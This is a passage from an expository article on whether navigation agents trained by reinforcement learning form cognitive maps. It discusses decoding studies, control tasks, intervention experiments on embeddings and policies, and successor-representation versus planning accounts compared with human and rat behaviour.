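The transplant shows that the memory contains useful information about the house. But only the second agent was trained to read a finished memory, so the transplant doesn't show that the first agent used this information.

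### Drawing the floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the final memory into a floor plan, a 96-by-96 grid of squares marked as free or blocked. They scored only squares within 2.5 m of somewhere the agent had been, using *intersection over union*, the area two plans share divided by the area that either of them covers. If the true plan has ten free squares and the decoder marks ten as free, five of them correctly, the score is 5/15, or 33%.

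The average score was 32.5% with trained memories and 12.5% with untrained ones. In the ten-square example, 12.5% would mean getting about two squares right. The test houses were new to both the agent and the decoder, so information specific to a house had to come from the memory.

However, much of a floor plan can be inferred from the agent's path alone, since every square it crossed must be free of obstacles. The decoder also learned typical house layouts. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often predicted a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues therefore describe the memory as necessary but not sufficient for these predictions.

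Other decoders estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders given the memory from a different trip. The errors were larger for positions on a detour, so the agent seems to forget its detours. Predictions of the agent's future position were better than chance about 10 steps ahead. Further ahead, the decoders made large errors when the agent was about to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that knew it was entering a dead end would not go in.

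Forgetting detours helps to explain the second agent's shortcuts, but it is also evidence against a map in O'Keefe and Nadel's sense. A dead end doesn't help the agent reach its current goal, but it is part of the layout, and another goal might lie inside it. Wijmans and colleagues describe the maps as selective and task-dependent.

### What the decoder can supply

A decoder can find a layout that the agent's memory does not contain. In the U-shaped corridor, suppose an agent's memory holds only the coordinates of its current cell, and a linear decoder learns to predict the number of steps to G:

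```
cell                A   B   C   D   E   F   G
true steps to G     6   5   4   3   2   1   0
linear decoder      5   5   5   3   1   1   1
```

The decoder accounts for 86% of the variance in route length. A more flexible decoder could store the correct route length for each of the seven positions and account for all of the variance. But the memory contains nothing about the wall. The decoder learned where the wall is from the correct route lengths in its training data.

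Wijmans and colleagues tested the decoder in new houses, where it could not reuse answers from training. It could still rely on general knowledge about houses. Giving it memories from the wrong trips shows how well it does with that knowledge alone, and Wijmans and colleagues ran this check when decoding the agent's past positions.

A *control task* measures a decoder's capacity to memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed such tasks for language models in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and compared a decoder's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on real grammatical labels. A control task for the corridor could assign each cell a random number. If the flexible decoder learns the random numbers as well as it learns the route lengths, its success with route lengths is weak evidence about what the memory contains.

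Linear decoders memorise less than nonlinear ones, but they can miss information stored in a more complicated form. This happened with the language-model agent, where a linear decoder could barely recover the grid layout. No single decoder is right for every case, so reporting results from both kinds gives a better idea of how accessible the information is.

Even a simple decoder needs to be tested on an untrained network for comparison. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love took pictures at 289 positions in a virtual laboratory, facing 24 directions at each, and passed them through networks designed to recognise objects. They trained linear decoders on 30% of the positions and tested them on the rest. The decoders recovered position, heading and distance to the nearest wall far better than chance, even when the networks had random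 weights.

Many individual units also met the criteria neuroscientists use to identify place cells, border cells (which respond near walls) or head-direction cells (which respond when the animal faces a particular direction). Untrained networks contained such units too. Removing the units with the strongest spatial responses harmed decoding no more than removing the same number of units at random.

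As with coordinates, the likely reason is that nearby positions give similar inputs, even to an untrained network. Decoding an agent's position from the activity of its visual network is therefore poor evidence that the agent learned a map.

Luo, Mok and Love concluded that spatial cell types are inevitable in complex networks and superfluous for spatial cognition. Reviewers for the journal eLife thought this conclusion was too strong. They objected that the units' responses were weaker and more dependent on heading than those of real place cells, that the study did not cover grid cells, and that decoding position from a large number of units is an easy test. One reviewer pointed out that place cells keep working in the dark, which a purely visual account can't explain. Luo, Mok and Love replied that they had offered a null model for testing claims about special cell types, not a model of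 the brain. The null model is easy to apply to artificial agents, since anyone can make an untrained copy of the network.

### Agents that can see

Blind agents are unusual, and the evidence from sighted ones is much weaker. Wijmans and colleagues could not use the transplant test on agents with a depth camera, because these already took nearly perfect paths and left a second agent little room to improve. They did train a decoder to draw floor plans, with mixed results:

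```
                                  trained    untrained
intersection over union           40.1%      42.9%
class-balanced accuracy           61.8%      53.1%
```

Class-balanced accuracy averages the share of free squares and the share of blocked squares that the decoder gets right. A decoder that marks every square as free would score 50% on this measure and, if 43% of the squares were free, 43% for intersection over union. The untrained scores are close to both figures, so the untrained memory may contain very little about the layout despite its higher overlap. But the trained memory is not far above chance even on the more favourable measure.

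Wijmans and colleagues conclude that this is not convincing evidence either way. They suggest that sighted agents may keep a sparser record, such as a topological graph, and use vision for the details. They also suspect that learning produces a map only when there is no easier solution.

Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with a Mole*, explain why an agent might learn to rely on sight instead of memory. An agent about to walk into a table can avoid it by remembering the table or by looking. Looking is easier to learn because the useful information does not have to survive many memory updates. They therefore trained a sighted agent's memory by passing it to a blind helper, which had to find its way to nearby points. Unlike in the transplant experiment, the helper's errors also changed the sighted agent, making its memory more useful to the helper.

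They then decoded a floor plan from each agent's memory and looked for routes on it from the agent's position to ten reachable points. After further training by reward, the agent that had trained with the blind helper and by copying shortest paths did better on routes than one trained only by reward, even though its plans overlapped less with the true ones:

```
                               reward only    with blind helper
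intersection over union        31.0%          19.8%
routes found                   37.9%          66.5%
```

For example, in the corridor, a plan that is correct except for a false wall at D gets six of the seven free cells right, a score of 86%, but has no route from A to G. A plan that leaves out the real wall scores only 78% but has a route. That route is two steps long instead of six, so counting routes can reward plans with too few walls. Bono and colleagues also compared route lengths on the decoded and true plans, and the agent trained with the helper still did better, by 14.7 to 10.1.

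The reward-only agent is the relevant one for whether learning to reach goals produces a map. The maps decoded from its memory contained part of the layout, but most were not good enough for planning routes. Adding noise to the simulated sensors and movements reduced its score for routes to 18.4%, while the other agent's score hardly changed. The comparison did not include an untrained network. Because the agents could see, an untrained network's memory might also have contained some information about the layout.

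More recent work has also found local information in sighted agents. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that ran on a real robot. They could decode which parts of a 3 × 3 m area were free, but found no evidence of correct long-term plans. The agent had also learned from labelled examples to output the position of its goal, so it was not trained on reward alone. Earlier, in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found information about which locations the agent could reach, whether the target was visible and how far the agent had come from its starting point. Information about nearby free space helps an agent avoid obstacles, but it does not include how distant rooms connect.

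Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, make the stronger claim that interaction with the environment is enough to produce a compact world model. They trained an agent with a recurrent memory on randomly generated mazes, using only sparse rewards, which lacked the step-by-step route information in Wijmans and colleagues' reward. They found a close linear relationship between the network's activity and the agent's trajectories. But activity that drives behaviour should be related to behaviour even if the agent has only good habits for mazes and no map. They also found that disturbing parts of the activity made navigation worse, which is evidence that the agent uses those parts to navigate.

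### Units that look like grid cells

Some researchers look for units in a network that behave like known kinds of brain cell, instead of decoding a layout. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei trained networks to keep track of their position from their own movements, a task called path integration. Some units responded at regularly spaced places, as grid cells do, and others responded near the boundary. That year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported grid-like units in a network trained for path integration, and showed that such units could help an agent navigate.

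In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the idea that training on path integration naturally produces grid-like units. They trained many networks on the task and reported that most learned it without developing such units. The units appeared only with particular design choices, especially in how the training target represented position. On this view, the earlier networks had grid-like units partly because their designers had chosen settings that produce them.

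Other work suggests that grid-like units need not be related to navigation. In *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, Mok and Love (2019) obtained place-like and grid-like units from a general method for grouping similar inputs. They attribute the pattern to the fairly even spread of positions in a typical navigation task. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) extended the search for grid-like units to a navigation network without memory and to networks that classify images.

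Researchers still debate the function of real grid cells. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the theories and interpret grid cells as precise codes for path integration under biological constraints. Even if that interpretation is right, a code for position does not record how places connect.

How the units respond to walls is therefore more informative than whether they exist. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict its next sensory observation without being told its location. The network develops both grid and place units, and removing a wall or joining two rooms changes their responses as it does in animals. The grid pattern also breaks into pieces in a hairpin maze, where walls divide the space into parallel corridors. These changes link the units to the layout,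 but the network learned to predict observations, not to reach goals. Wijmans and colleagues left open whether their blind agents have grid-like units.

### Foraging without a fixed goal

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for spatial memory in agents that have to survive. In each episode, an agent enters a new arena of 96 by 96 squares and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that it has no separate world model to plan with. It is not goal-conditioned, because it receives no goal.

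The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned to places where they had found food. In 7,978 choices between such places, they preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid places where they had met predators. Agents without a memory often got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

A linear decoder could recover an agent's position from the 512 numbers in its memory, both at the present step and 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the decoder on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. They interpret the results as evidence that memory and planning can emerge without an explicit world model.

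But these agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to where they had started. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this training target, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance. So, as they note, reward alone did not produce the position code that the decoder found. The blind agents, by contrast, had no additional target, and their input included their position.

Decoding future positions is also weak evidence of planning. An agent near the left edge of an arena is likely to be further right 100 steps later, whether or not it has a plan, so its present position already helps predict its future one. The same decoder worked in arenas with different layouts, as one would expect if it decoded coordinates rather than a map of each arena.

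Removing the position target made the agents perform worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and had little effect on how they moved. Agents trained by reward alone may therefore use some other information to find their way back to food, or they may encode position in a form that a linear decoder misses. A more flexible decoder, tested against an untrained network, could help to distinguish these possibilities. A transplant like the one for blind agents could also help, with a second forager starting with the first one's memory and having to find the food.

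## Does the agent act on the map?

Finding a layout in an agent's activations doesn't show that the layout affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent in the U-shaped corridor picks its moves from the table of 42 entries, while another part of its network computes how far along the corridor it is, from 0 at A to 6 at G. A decoder could read this number perfectly, and the differences between the numbers for any two cells would equal the graph distance between them. But if nothing else in the network uses the number, setting it to zero would leave every move unchanged.

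### Information that nothing reads

Real networks contain unused information too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing neural networks, describes some of it as "leftover" from earlier processing. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a language model answered a question wrongly, a linear decoder recovered the correct answer from the model's final layer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

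A network can also use information that a decoder fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the network's answer, although decoders recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, decoders could recover the count from these vectors, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

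Neuroscientists face the same problem with place cells, because a recording shows only that a cell's activity correlates with the animal's location. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) used light to activate a small number of place cells for important locations in a virtual environment. This was enough to bias the mice's behaviour in a spatial memory task.

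The simplest intervention on an artificial agent is to remove part of its network, but the result can be hard to interpret. Dwivedi and colleagues removed the 50 units most useful for decoding which places an agent could reach, and the agent's success at navigating to given points fell almost to zero. However, the most useful of these units had nearly the same value at every step. Such a unit can hold almost no information about which places are currently reachable, but later layers may depend on its usual value. So the agent may have failed because the removal damaged the network rather than because it lost a map.

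A more informative test is to replace a representation with another that the network might normally receive, and predict how behaviour should change. If the agent at D acts on the unrolled corridor, changing its goal from 6 to 0 should make it turn left instead of right. General damage would be unlikely to cause that particular change.

### A policy that reads its critic's embedding

An ordinary contrastive agent has a critic that learns embeddings, but its policy receives the goal as plain coordinates. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, by Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, changes what the policy receives. If ψ(s) is the embedding of the agent's current position and ψ(g) that of the goal, the method computes

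- v = ψ(g) − ψ(s)
- distance r = ‖v‖
- direction d = v / r

The policy receives d, r and the full physical state, including the robot's position, speed and joint angles. In tasks where a robot moves an object, ψ(s) is the embedding of the object's position.

In the corridor, the difference in coordinates between A and G points right, into the wall. If the embedding unrolls the corridor into a line, the distance from A to G is 6, and the direction is +1 all the way to G. Because the policy also takes the agent's current position as input, it can learn to turn +1 into a move down at A, right at C and up at F.

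Only the contrastive loss updates the embeddings; training the policy does not change them. While collecting experience, the agent aims for intermediate targets, or waypoints. Every 25 steps, it draws 32 candidates from a pool of 512 recently visited states and picks the one whose embedding has the highest inner product with the goal's. After training, it aims directly for the final goal.

Swaminathan and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary contrastive agent on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The direction-conditioned agent had a higher final success rate on seven of them. The largest gain was on a task where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a nearby target, where the direction-conditioned agent had a 55.4% success rate and the ordinary agent 4.4%. An ordinary policy with the same number of parameters reached only 4.7%, so network size does not explain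 the gain.

But this gain may have little to do with routes, since the arm has no maze to navigate. The policy may benefit just from receiving the goal relative to the object's current position. Giving a policy the direction and distance in plain coordinates would test this.

### Better distances, same success

To compare the embeddings with true routes, Swaminathan and colleagues used a simpler agent, a point that moves under forces in a U-shaped maze. They trained five embeddings with each method and measured 100,128 pairs of positions:

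```
                                      ordinary    direction-conditioned
rank correlation with
  graph distance                       0.471       0.756
  straight-line distance               0.456       0.690
correct first move                     64.7%       70.9%
```

The last row covers 2,336 pairs where heading straight towards the goal conflicts with the shortest route. For each pair, the test checks whether the learned distance falls fastest in the direction of a correct first move.

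The direction-conditioned agent's embedding had a higher correlation with graph distance in all five runs. In an open room, its correlations with graph and straight-line distance differed by less than 0.001 on average, but in the U-maze the correlation with graph distance was 0.065 higher. So the wall affected the embedding, although much of the 0.756 correlation could come from tracking position. The evidence from first moves is weaker, because the difference of about 6 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation across the ordinary agent's runs (10.1 points).

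Both agents train their embeddings with the same loss, so the closer match probably comes from differences in the experience they collect. The comparison uses distances between two goal embeddings, which the contrastive loss does not directly constrain, so it may understate how well the ordinary critic evaluates routes.

The closer match did not lead to more success. Averaged over training, the direction-conditioned agent reached 84.7% of its goals in this maze, and the ordinary agent reached 84.6%. In the open room, the ordinary agent did better.

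The waypoints may hide some of the benefit, since they can slow learning when the agent could already reach its final goals. In a separate comparison in a U-maze, the direction-conditioned agent averaged 88.5% without waypoints and 85.4% with them, while the ordinary agent averaged 84.6%, but the results varied too much between runs for these differences to be reliable. An ordinary policy may also learn good routes through one small maze from coordinates alone. So a higher correlation with graph distance doesn't by itself predict that an agent will reach more goals.

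### Reversing the direction

Swaminathan and colleagues then tested whether trained policies use the direction they receive. They kept the policy, the embeddings, the distance and the starting conditions the same and changed only d. The agent was a wheeled robot in another U-shaped maze, which could move forward and turn but not move sideways.

The robot reached 45.8% of its goals when given the correct direction, but only 0.2% (one success in 504 trials) when given the reverse. Its success rate also fell substantially when it was given the direction to a different goal, a direction at right angles to the correct one, or a vector of zeros.

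A similar test used a robot that pushes a puck to a target. The direction describes where the puck should go, and the policy has to work out from the physical state which side of the puck to approach. The policy succeeded in 35.9% of cases, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary contrastive agent, and touched the puck on the correct side more often (55.1% against 43.7%). Reversing the direction cut success to 2.9%, but the robot still touched the puck frequently, so the reversal mainly affected whether contact moved the puck towards the target.

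These experiments show that the policies act on the direction. However, direction and distance are the only information they receive about the goal, so any policy that can reach many different goals has to use them. Reversing the goal coordinates of an ordinary agent would presumably ruin its performance too.

It is harder to show that the policy benefits from how the embedding represents walls. Since the policy also receives the agent's position, it could use the direction and distance as a code for the goal's location and learn a separate behavior for each location. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* found that even random goal codes made little difference to its agents' success. As with G4RL, an embedding that records positions but leaves out walls would serve as a control, because policies trained on it should do worse in mazes if information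 about routes around walls helps them.

### Replacing the goal with a point on the way

An agent following the shortest route to a goal should take the same next action if its goal is instead a point halfway along that route. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) calls this property planning invariance and links it to an agent's ability to reach distant goals after training only on nearby ones.

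Swaminathan and colleagues tested it on three trained policies, with 20,000 pairs of starts and goals for each. They replaced the goal either with the midpoint of a shortest route or with a point off the route at the same distance from the start. They then compared the new action with the original one using the cosine, which is 1 for actions in the same direction, 0 for actions at right angles and −1 for opposite actions:

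```
                                     on the route    off the route
cosine with the original action      0.789           -0.072
first move agrees with the route     95.2%           41.9%
```

The geometry of the embedding helps to explain this. Let a be the embedding distance from the current state to the waypoint, b from the waypoint to the goal, and c from the current state to the goal. The detour through the waypoint then adds h = a + b − c. Swaminathan and colleagues prove that the directions to the waypoint and the goal, as vectors of length 1, satisfy

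‖difference in direction‖² = h(b + c − a) / ac ≤ 2h / a

If A is the current cell, D the waypoint and G the goal, then h = 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 in the unrolled corridor, so D and G lie in the same direction from A. In plain coordinates, h is about 2.47 and the two directions are 63° apart. The policy also receives the distance, which differs between D and G even in the unrolled corridor, so it must learn to respond similarly to D and G.

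But the table of 42 entries would pass this test perfectly, because it gives the same next move from A whether the goal is D or G. The result shows that the policies act consistently along a route, but it does not distinguish a map from well-learned habits.

An algorithm can also make poor use of the geometry it has, as the agent's rule for choosing waypoints does. When Swaminathan and colleagues drew 32 random candidates, at least one lay on a shortest route to the goal in 77.7% of draws. The agent's inner-product rule chose such a candidate in only 12.9 to 18.8% of draws, compared with 8.3% for a random choice. A rule that minimised a + b, using the same embeddings, chose one in 28.6 to 33.0%.

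### Policies that do not receive the embedding

The direction-conditioned policy acts on its critic's embedding because its designers made the embedding an input. This result does not extend to ordinary policies, which receive raw goal coordinates. An ordinary critic's embeddings shape the policy during training, but the agent can act without the critic afterward.

One experiment suggests that ordinary critics contain information that another policy could use. Swaminathan and colleagues froze the embeddings from the critic of an ordinary agent trained in a large maze, then trained a new direction-conditioned policy on them. The new policy reached 23.0% of its goals, compared with 25.4% for a direction-conditioned agent that learned its own embeddings. This was a single training run, and the frozen embeddings had already been trained for 50 million steps. The experiment does not show that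 the ordinary agent's own policy used the information in them.

Researchers have to intervene inside an ordinary policy to find out what it uses. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, did this with agents that had to find a goal in a new 8 × 8 grid on every trial. The agents had rough information about where the goal and some landmarks were. At each step, they could choose a direction or one of the objects in the neighbouring squares.

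In each of 20 trained networks, Lan and colleagues found the ten memory units that best explained the agent's choice of direction ("vector" units) and the ten that best explained its choice of object ("transition" units). Removing the vector units hurt performance more when the agent could choose only directions, and removing the transition units hurt it more when the agent could choose only objects. In each case, removing ten units that explained neither choice did less harm.

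Each removal impaired a particular way of navigating, so general damage probably doesn't explain the results. The positions of the agent and the goal could also be decoded most accurately from the vector units, which links the decoded information to units the agent uses. But Lan and colleagues selected the units by how well they explained the agent's choices, so some of this pattern was expected. Also, positions alone don't specify which squares connect.

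*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model had an internal map or only a running record of moves by setting its internal vectors for all past moves to zero at the input to a chosen layer. By layer 8, a model trained on foraging paths no longer needed those vectors, which suggests that it had combined the moves into a self-sufficient representation. Models trained on shortest paths, a task closer to goal-reaching, showed less evidence of a stable map because they seemed to keep updating their position from the moves.

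### An agent drawn to states that resemble its goal

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) describes a contrastive agent that pursues one difficult goal throughout training and never receives a reward. In one task, the agent had to move a block into a bin with a robot arm. It learned to move the arm's hand, push the block and pick the block up before it first completed the task. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach could not fully explain why the agent explored so well.

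Bastankhah and colleagues propose an explanation based on *goal similarity*, the inner product ψ(s)·ψ(g) between the embeddings of a state and the goal. The method scales all embeddings to length 1, so goal similarity lies between −1 and 1. The policy chooses actions with a high score φ(s,a)·ψ(g). They assume that training makes φ(s,a) equal to the average embedding of the states that follow. The score is then

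φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) × average of [ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. This has the same form as the total reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, with goal similarity as the reward. The theorem therefore predicts that the agent will seek states whose embeddings resemble the goal's, even if they are nowhere near the goal.

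In most cases, φ(s,a) cannot exactly equal the average embedding of future states, as the theorem assumes. φ(s,a) has length 1, but an average of vectors of length 1 is shorter than that unless they are all the same. Bastankhah and colleagues also consider high-dimensional embeddings spread evenly over a sphere, where the average is approximately φ(s,a) multiplied by a small constant. This leaves the best action unchanged. In a real network, the multiplier may differ between actions, so the theorem is better treated as a prediction to test.

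Their second theorem explains why the agent does not stay in the first place that resembles the goal. At the start of training, all embeddings are similar, so every state resembles the goal. Suppose each embedding consists of a shared part, 0.9ψ(g), and an individual part at right angles to ψ(g). The shared part adds 0.81 to every score, so it doesn't help distinguish real futures from random ones. Since each embedding has length 1, the individual parts can add at most 0.19. If the shared part shrinks to zero, they can add up to 1. Training therefore removes the shared part from the embeddings of states the agent visits, and those states' similarity to the goal falls to 0.

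The proof assumes that the agent has not found the goal, that the goal's embedding stays fixed, and that all embeddings start in the same symmetrical way. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states that led there. In the experiments, goal similarity then rose along the successful path and the agent followed that path again, though Bastankhah and colleagues did not prove that this must happen.

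The researchers also built a version without neural networks to check whether the behaviour depends on them. This version stores 16 numbers for each state in a table and receives the true result of every action. They ran it in a maze of four rooms and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. In the puzzle, the states the agent visited most had lower goal similarity before its first success and higher similarity afterwards.

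When the researchers replaced the vectors with a table of similarities, one for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples and ended with a low success rate. They conclude that exploration depends on storing states as compact vectors, not on the neural network or the contrastive loss alone.

### Moving the agent and editing its embeddings

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the first theorem with three experiments on the neural-network version:

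- **Moving the start.** At several points in training, they placed the agent closer to the goal. It went to the nearest region with high goal similarity, even when it could have reached the goal by a shorter path.
- **Creating a false goal.** They gave a patch of floor in one of the four rooms the same embedding as the goal. The agent visited that room much more, and often made a detour to the patch even on trips that reached the real goal.
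- **Marking a room as undesirable.** They gave every state in one room the embedding −ψ(g), the opposite of the goal's. The agent avoided the room during training and testing, and found other ways to the goal.

The two edits are strong evidence that goal similarity influences behaviour, because they push the agent in opposite directions, as the theorem predicts. But they differ from reversing the direction in a trained policy. The policy in this version is a separate network that learns from the critic, so the edited embeddings affect what it learns, much as changing the agent's reward during training would.

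Bastankhah and colleagues present the third experiment as a first step towards safer exploration, since designers could keep an agent out of dangerous areas by editing embeddings instead of writing a reward. But the designers would need to know in advance which states are dangerous. And if goal similarity works as a reward, a low value only discourages the agent from entering a room, so the agent might still cross it if the states beyond looked promising enough.

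### A map of the layout or a record of the search?

Goal similarity by itself records where the goal might still be. If the agent has searched A to D in the corridor without success, its goal similarity may be close to 0 there and high at E, F and G. The agent can use these seven numbers to choose which cells to try next, but not to work out which cells connect. Bastankhah and colleagues compare the process to R-MAX, an older exploration algorithm that treats every state as highly rewarding until experience shows otherwise.

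The full embeddings contain more than this record. In one experiment with the table version, Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent a goal that did not exist in the maze. The state embeddings gradually became perpendicular to the goal's embedding, but those of states in the same room stayed clustered together. All the embeddings had started as one shared vector plus independent noise, so the grouping by room came from learning.

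In the table version, we can work out exactly whether the agent uses this grouping when it acts. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp[ψ(s′)·ψ(g) / τ]

where s′ is the next state and τ controls how random the choice is. Any part of ψ(s′) at right angles to ψ(g) adds nothing to the inner product. So the grouping by room is present but has no direct effect on the agent's choice. It may still have an indirect effect, by changing how training updates the goal similarities. The knowledge of which state follows each action does affect the choice directly, but the designers supplied it.

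In the experiment with the imaginary goal, the agent wandered at random indefinitely once every state had a goal similarity of 0, even though its embeddings still grouped the states by room.

The edits to the neural-network version replaced each state's whole embedding, so they cannot separate the two kinds of information. A cleaner intervention would keep every state's similarity to the goal the same and swap only the parts of two rooms' embeddings that are perpendicular to the goal. Another option is to leave the embeddings unchanged and give the trained agent a different state as its goal. The parts perpendicular to the old goal would then help determine its moves, and its success at reaching the new goal would show whether those parts contain a usable layout.

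## Does the agent adapt when the route or the goal changes?

Memorised routes can pass for a map until something changes, so researchers change something and watch what the agent does next. The U-shaped corridor allows four such tests:

- Training never used F as a goal, and the agent now has to reach it.
- The wall cell between A and G opens, creating a shortcut.
- Once that shortcut exists, something blocks D, so that some trips need a detour.
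- The agent has seen trips from A to D and from D to G, but none from A to G, and now has to make the whole trip.

An agent can pass some of these tests without a map, and some map-like representations are not enough to pass all of them.

### New rewards and new connections

Psychologists distinguish two types of change. In *reward revaluation*, the reward at a place changes, as when food appeared in the goal box for Tolman's rats. In *transition revaluation*, the connections between places change, as when a door opens. Giving a goal-conditioned agent a different goal is a form of reward revaluation, because the connections stay the same.

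An agent that stores a successor representation, the table of expected discounted visits to each state, copes well with new rewards but badly with new connections. Suppose an agent has wandered at random in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, and has stored a row of expected visits for each move in each cell. Parts of four rows are:

```
expected visits to       A      G
at D, moving left       0.83   0.37
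at D, moving right      0.37   0.83
at B, moving up         2.08   0.25
at B, moving down       0.83   0.37
```

To value a move, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each cell by the reward there and adds the results. If the goal has a reward of 1 and all other cells have 0, the value is the entry in the goal's column. With G as its goal, the agent at D compares 0.37 with 0.83 and moves right. If the goal changes to A, it uses A's column and moves left, without any new learning. *Reward Bases*, which models how animals learn about several types of reward, also notes that an agent with a stored table can recompute its values immediately after any change in rewards.

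Now suppose the wall cell between A and G, which we'll call H, opens. The agent walks through it once, from A to H to G. After each move, it adjusts the row for that move towards its predictions for the next one, so the walk changes only the rows for moving right at A and at H. The rows for B still contain 0.25 and 0.37, so an agent going from B to G still starts the long way, towards C.

Correcting this takes several trips. When the agent first leaves A through the door, it has no predictions for H, so the row for A gains no information about G. It then learns that H leads to G, and a second trip through the door corrects the row for A. The row for moving up at B changes only when the agent makes that move, which it still rates as the worse option. If it wandered at random for long enough with the door open, the values at B would become 0.96 for moving up and 0.65 for moving down, and it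 would choose to move up. Between trips, the agent could replay remembered moves to make the same updates with less walking.

An agent that replans over a state graph needs only the first walk to adapt. It adds the links from A to H and from H to G, then searches outwards from its goal, G. F and H are one step from G, A and E are two, B and D are three, and C is four. At B, the agent turns round because A is closer to the goal than C. For a new goal, it runs the same search from a different cell. If it later finds D blocked, it deletes the links through D and searches again, whereas an agent with stored visit counts keeps heading for D until it has relearned the affected rows.

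A successor representation doesn't guarantee success with new rewards either, because its predictions depend on how the agent behaved while learning. Suppose the agent had always headed for G. If it moved left from D to C, it would then turn straight back, so the expected visits to A would be 0 for both moves at D. If the goal then changed to A, the table would give the agent no reason to prefer left.

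### How people respond to the two changes

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments based on this difference. In the first, 58 people played 20 short games. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task, participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each leading to a different reward. They then saw sequences starting from the second picture. In some games the final rewards had swapped places, and in others the third pictures had. Participants then said which of the two first pictures they preferred. They had not seen either picture since the change, so they had to work out how the change affected their choice.

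An agent that plans with a full model should adapt equally well whether the rewards or the connections change, whereas one that relies only on a stored successor representation should adapt only when the rewards change. Participants adjusted their preferences in both cases, but more when the rewards changed. They showed no significant shift in control games where nothing changed, and they took longest to answer after a change in connections. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with some planning.

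People might learn new connections more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner that does this, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for connections. Momennejad and colleagues had already tested the idea in their second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards. In one condition, a large new reward changed the best move in a middle room, and therefore the best first move. The connections stayed the same, so slow learning of connections should not have mattered. But participants adapted about as poorly as when the connections changed, and less often than in ordinary reward revaluation. This is consistent with people relying on stored predictions, which assume they will keep making the old move in the middle room.

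### A maze that changes every ten trials

These tasks had only a few steps. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) tested navigation in an arena made from a 10 × 10 grid of removable floor sections. Nine rats ran in the real arena, where a hidden location gave chocolate milk. Eighteen people explored a virtual copy with a headset and earned money at the same location. After training on the complete floor, both groups faced the same 25 layouts with sections missing and had ten trials on each. They had 45 seconds per trial to reach the goal, which never moved.

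De Cothi and colleagues compared their paths with three learning algorithms. One was model-free, storing only the value of each move. Another stored a successor representation. The third learned the connections and searched through them for a route. For each person and rat, the researchers made the algorithms follow the same path and calculated how probable each of them made the choices along it:

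```

people    rats
trials that the successor agent fits best      70%      60%
log-likelihood advantage over the planner      538      225
log-likelihood advantage over model-free     1,911      842
```

The simulated agents behaved much as the corridor example suggests. Model-free agents kept returning to the part of the maze near their old route and often failed when they first had to move away from the goal. Successor agents made similar errors at first but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. Planners reached the goal most often, but they too had to explore each new layout before they could search it properly.

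People's paths were closer to the planner's than to the successor agent's in the first five trials on a new layout. In the last five, when the routes were longer, the successor agent came closer. Both people and rats sometimes took a nearly optimal path on their first attempt. Stored visit counts from the previous layout do not easily explain this, but the people and rats may have seen some of the gaps on the way, and the rats could see more of the maze than the people.

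The comparison shows which of three algorithms fits the behavior best, but it doesn't establish that a brain runs that algorithm. Success rates were a poor guide to method here, since the planner's success rate was closest to people's overall, but the successor agent's choices were more like theirs. An artificial agent's wrong turns just after a change may likewise reveal more about its method than the number of goals it reaches.

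### Joining trips that were never joined

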